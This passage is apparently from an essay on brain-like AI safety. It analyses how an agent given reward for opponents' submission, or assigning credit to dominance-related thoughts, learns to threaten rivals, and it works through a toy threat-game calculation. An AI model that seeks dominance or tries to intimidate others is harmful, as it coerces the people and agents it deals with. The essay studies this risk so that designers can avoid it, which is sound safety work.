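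### An agent rewarded for dominance

Correct credit could even make an agent more aggressive if the agent finds dominance rewarding in itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, suggests in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that people have an innate "drive to feel feared". On this view, the brain detects that another person is afraid or submissive and combines this with bodily arousal to produce a reward. Such a drive would make evolutionary sense, because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without fighting for them.

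To add this effect to the threat game, suppose the agent gets an extra 0.1 whenever its opponent cowers, and opponents cower in 60% of games after a threat and 10% after restraint. The extra reward then averages 0.06 after a threat and 0.01 after restraint. Threatening therefore earns 0.05 more on average, although it still wins no more games, and θ rises by 0.0025 per game at p = 0.5. The agent is not making an error, because its threats cause the cowering. Removing noise from its credit would only help it learn to threaten more reliably.

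An agent rewarded when its opponents submit differs from one that finds fighting itself rewarding, as the rats and mice in earlier experiments may have done. It should lose interest in threatening opponents that never cower, and it should take up any other behaviour that makes opponents cower, including peaceful displays of strength. A researcher could tell the two apart by continuing to train the agent against opponents that lose just as often but show no fear.

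The case for such a drive in people is still weak. Byrnes calls the proposal sketchy and incomplete, and models it on a similar circuit proposed for compassion and spite. People may instead seek dominance because it brings them other things they want. Correct credit would then strengthen dominance-seeking only where it brings those things, much as correct credit strengthens use of the beam in Gathering.

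A brain-like AI also doesn't need every human drive. Byrnes writes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the aim of studying status-seeking is to understand social instincts in general, not necessarily to build AI that seeks status. A designer who left out the reward for submission would remove this reason to threaten.

Leaving it out might not be enough if the agent assigns credit as Byrnes thinks the brain does. In that account, credit goes roughly to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives, and the first idea that predicts rewards well tends to stay even if another would predict them equally well. An agent that is thinking about dominating its rival whenever it wins could therefore come to value dominance itself. If it later wins just as often without dominating anyone, the prediction fails and the value should fade, but an agent that dominates its rival in every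 game never gets that evidence.
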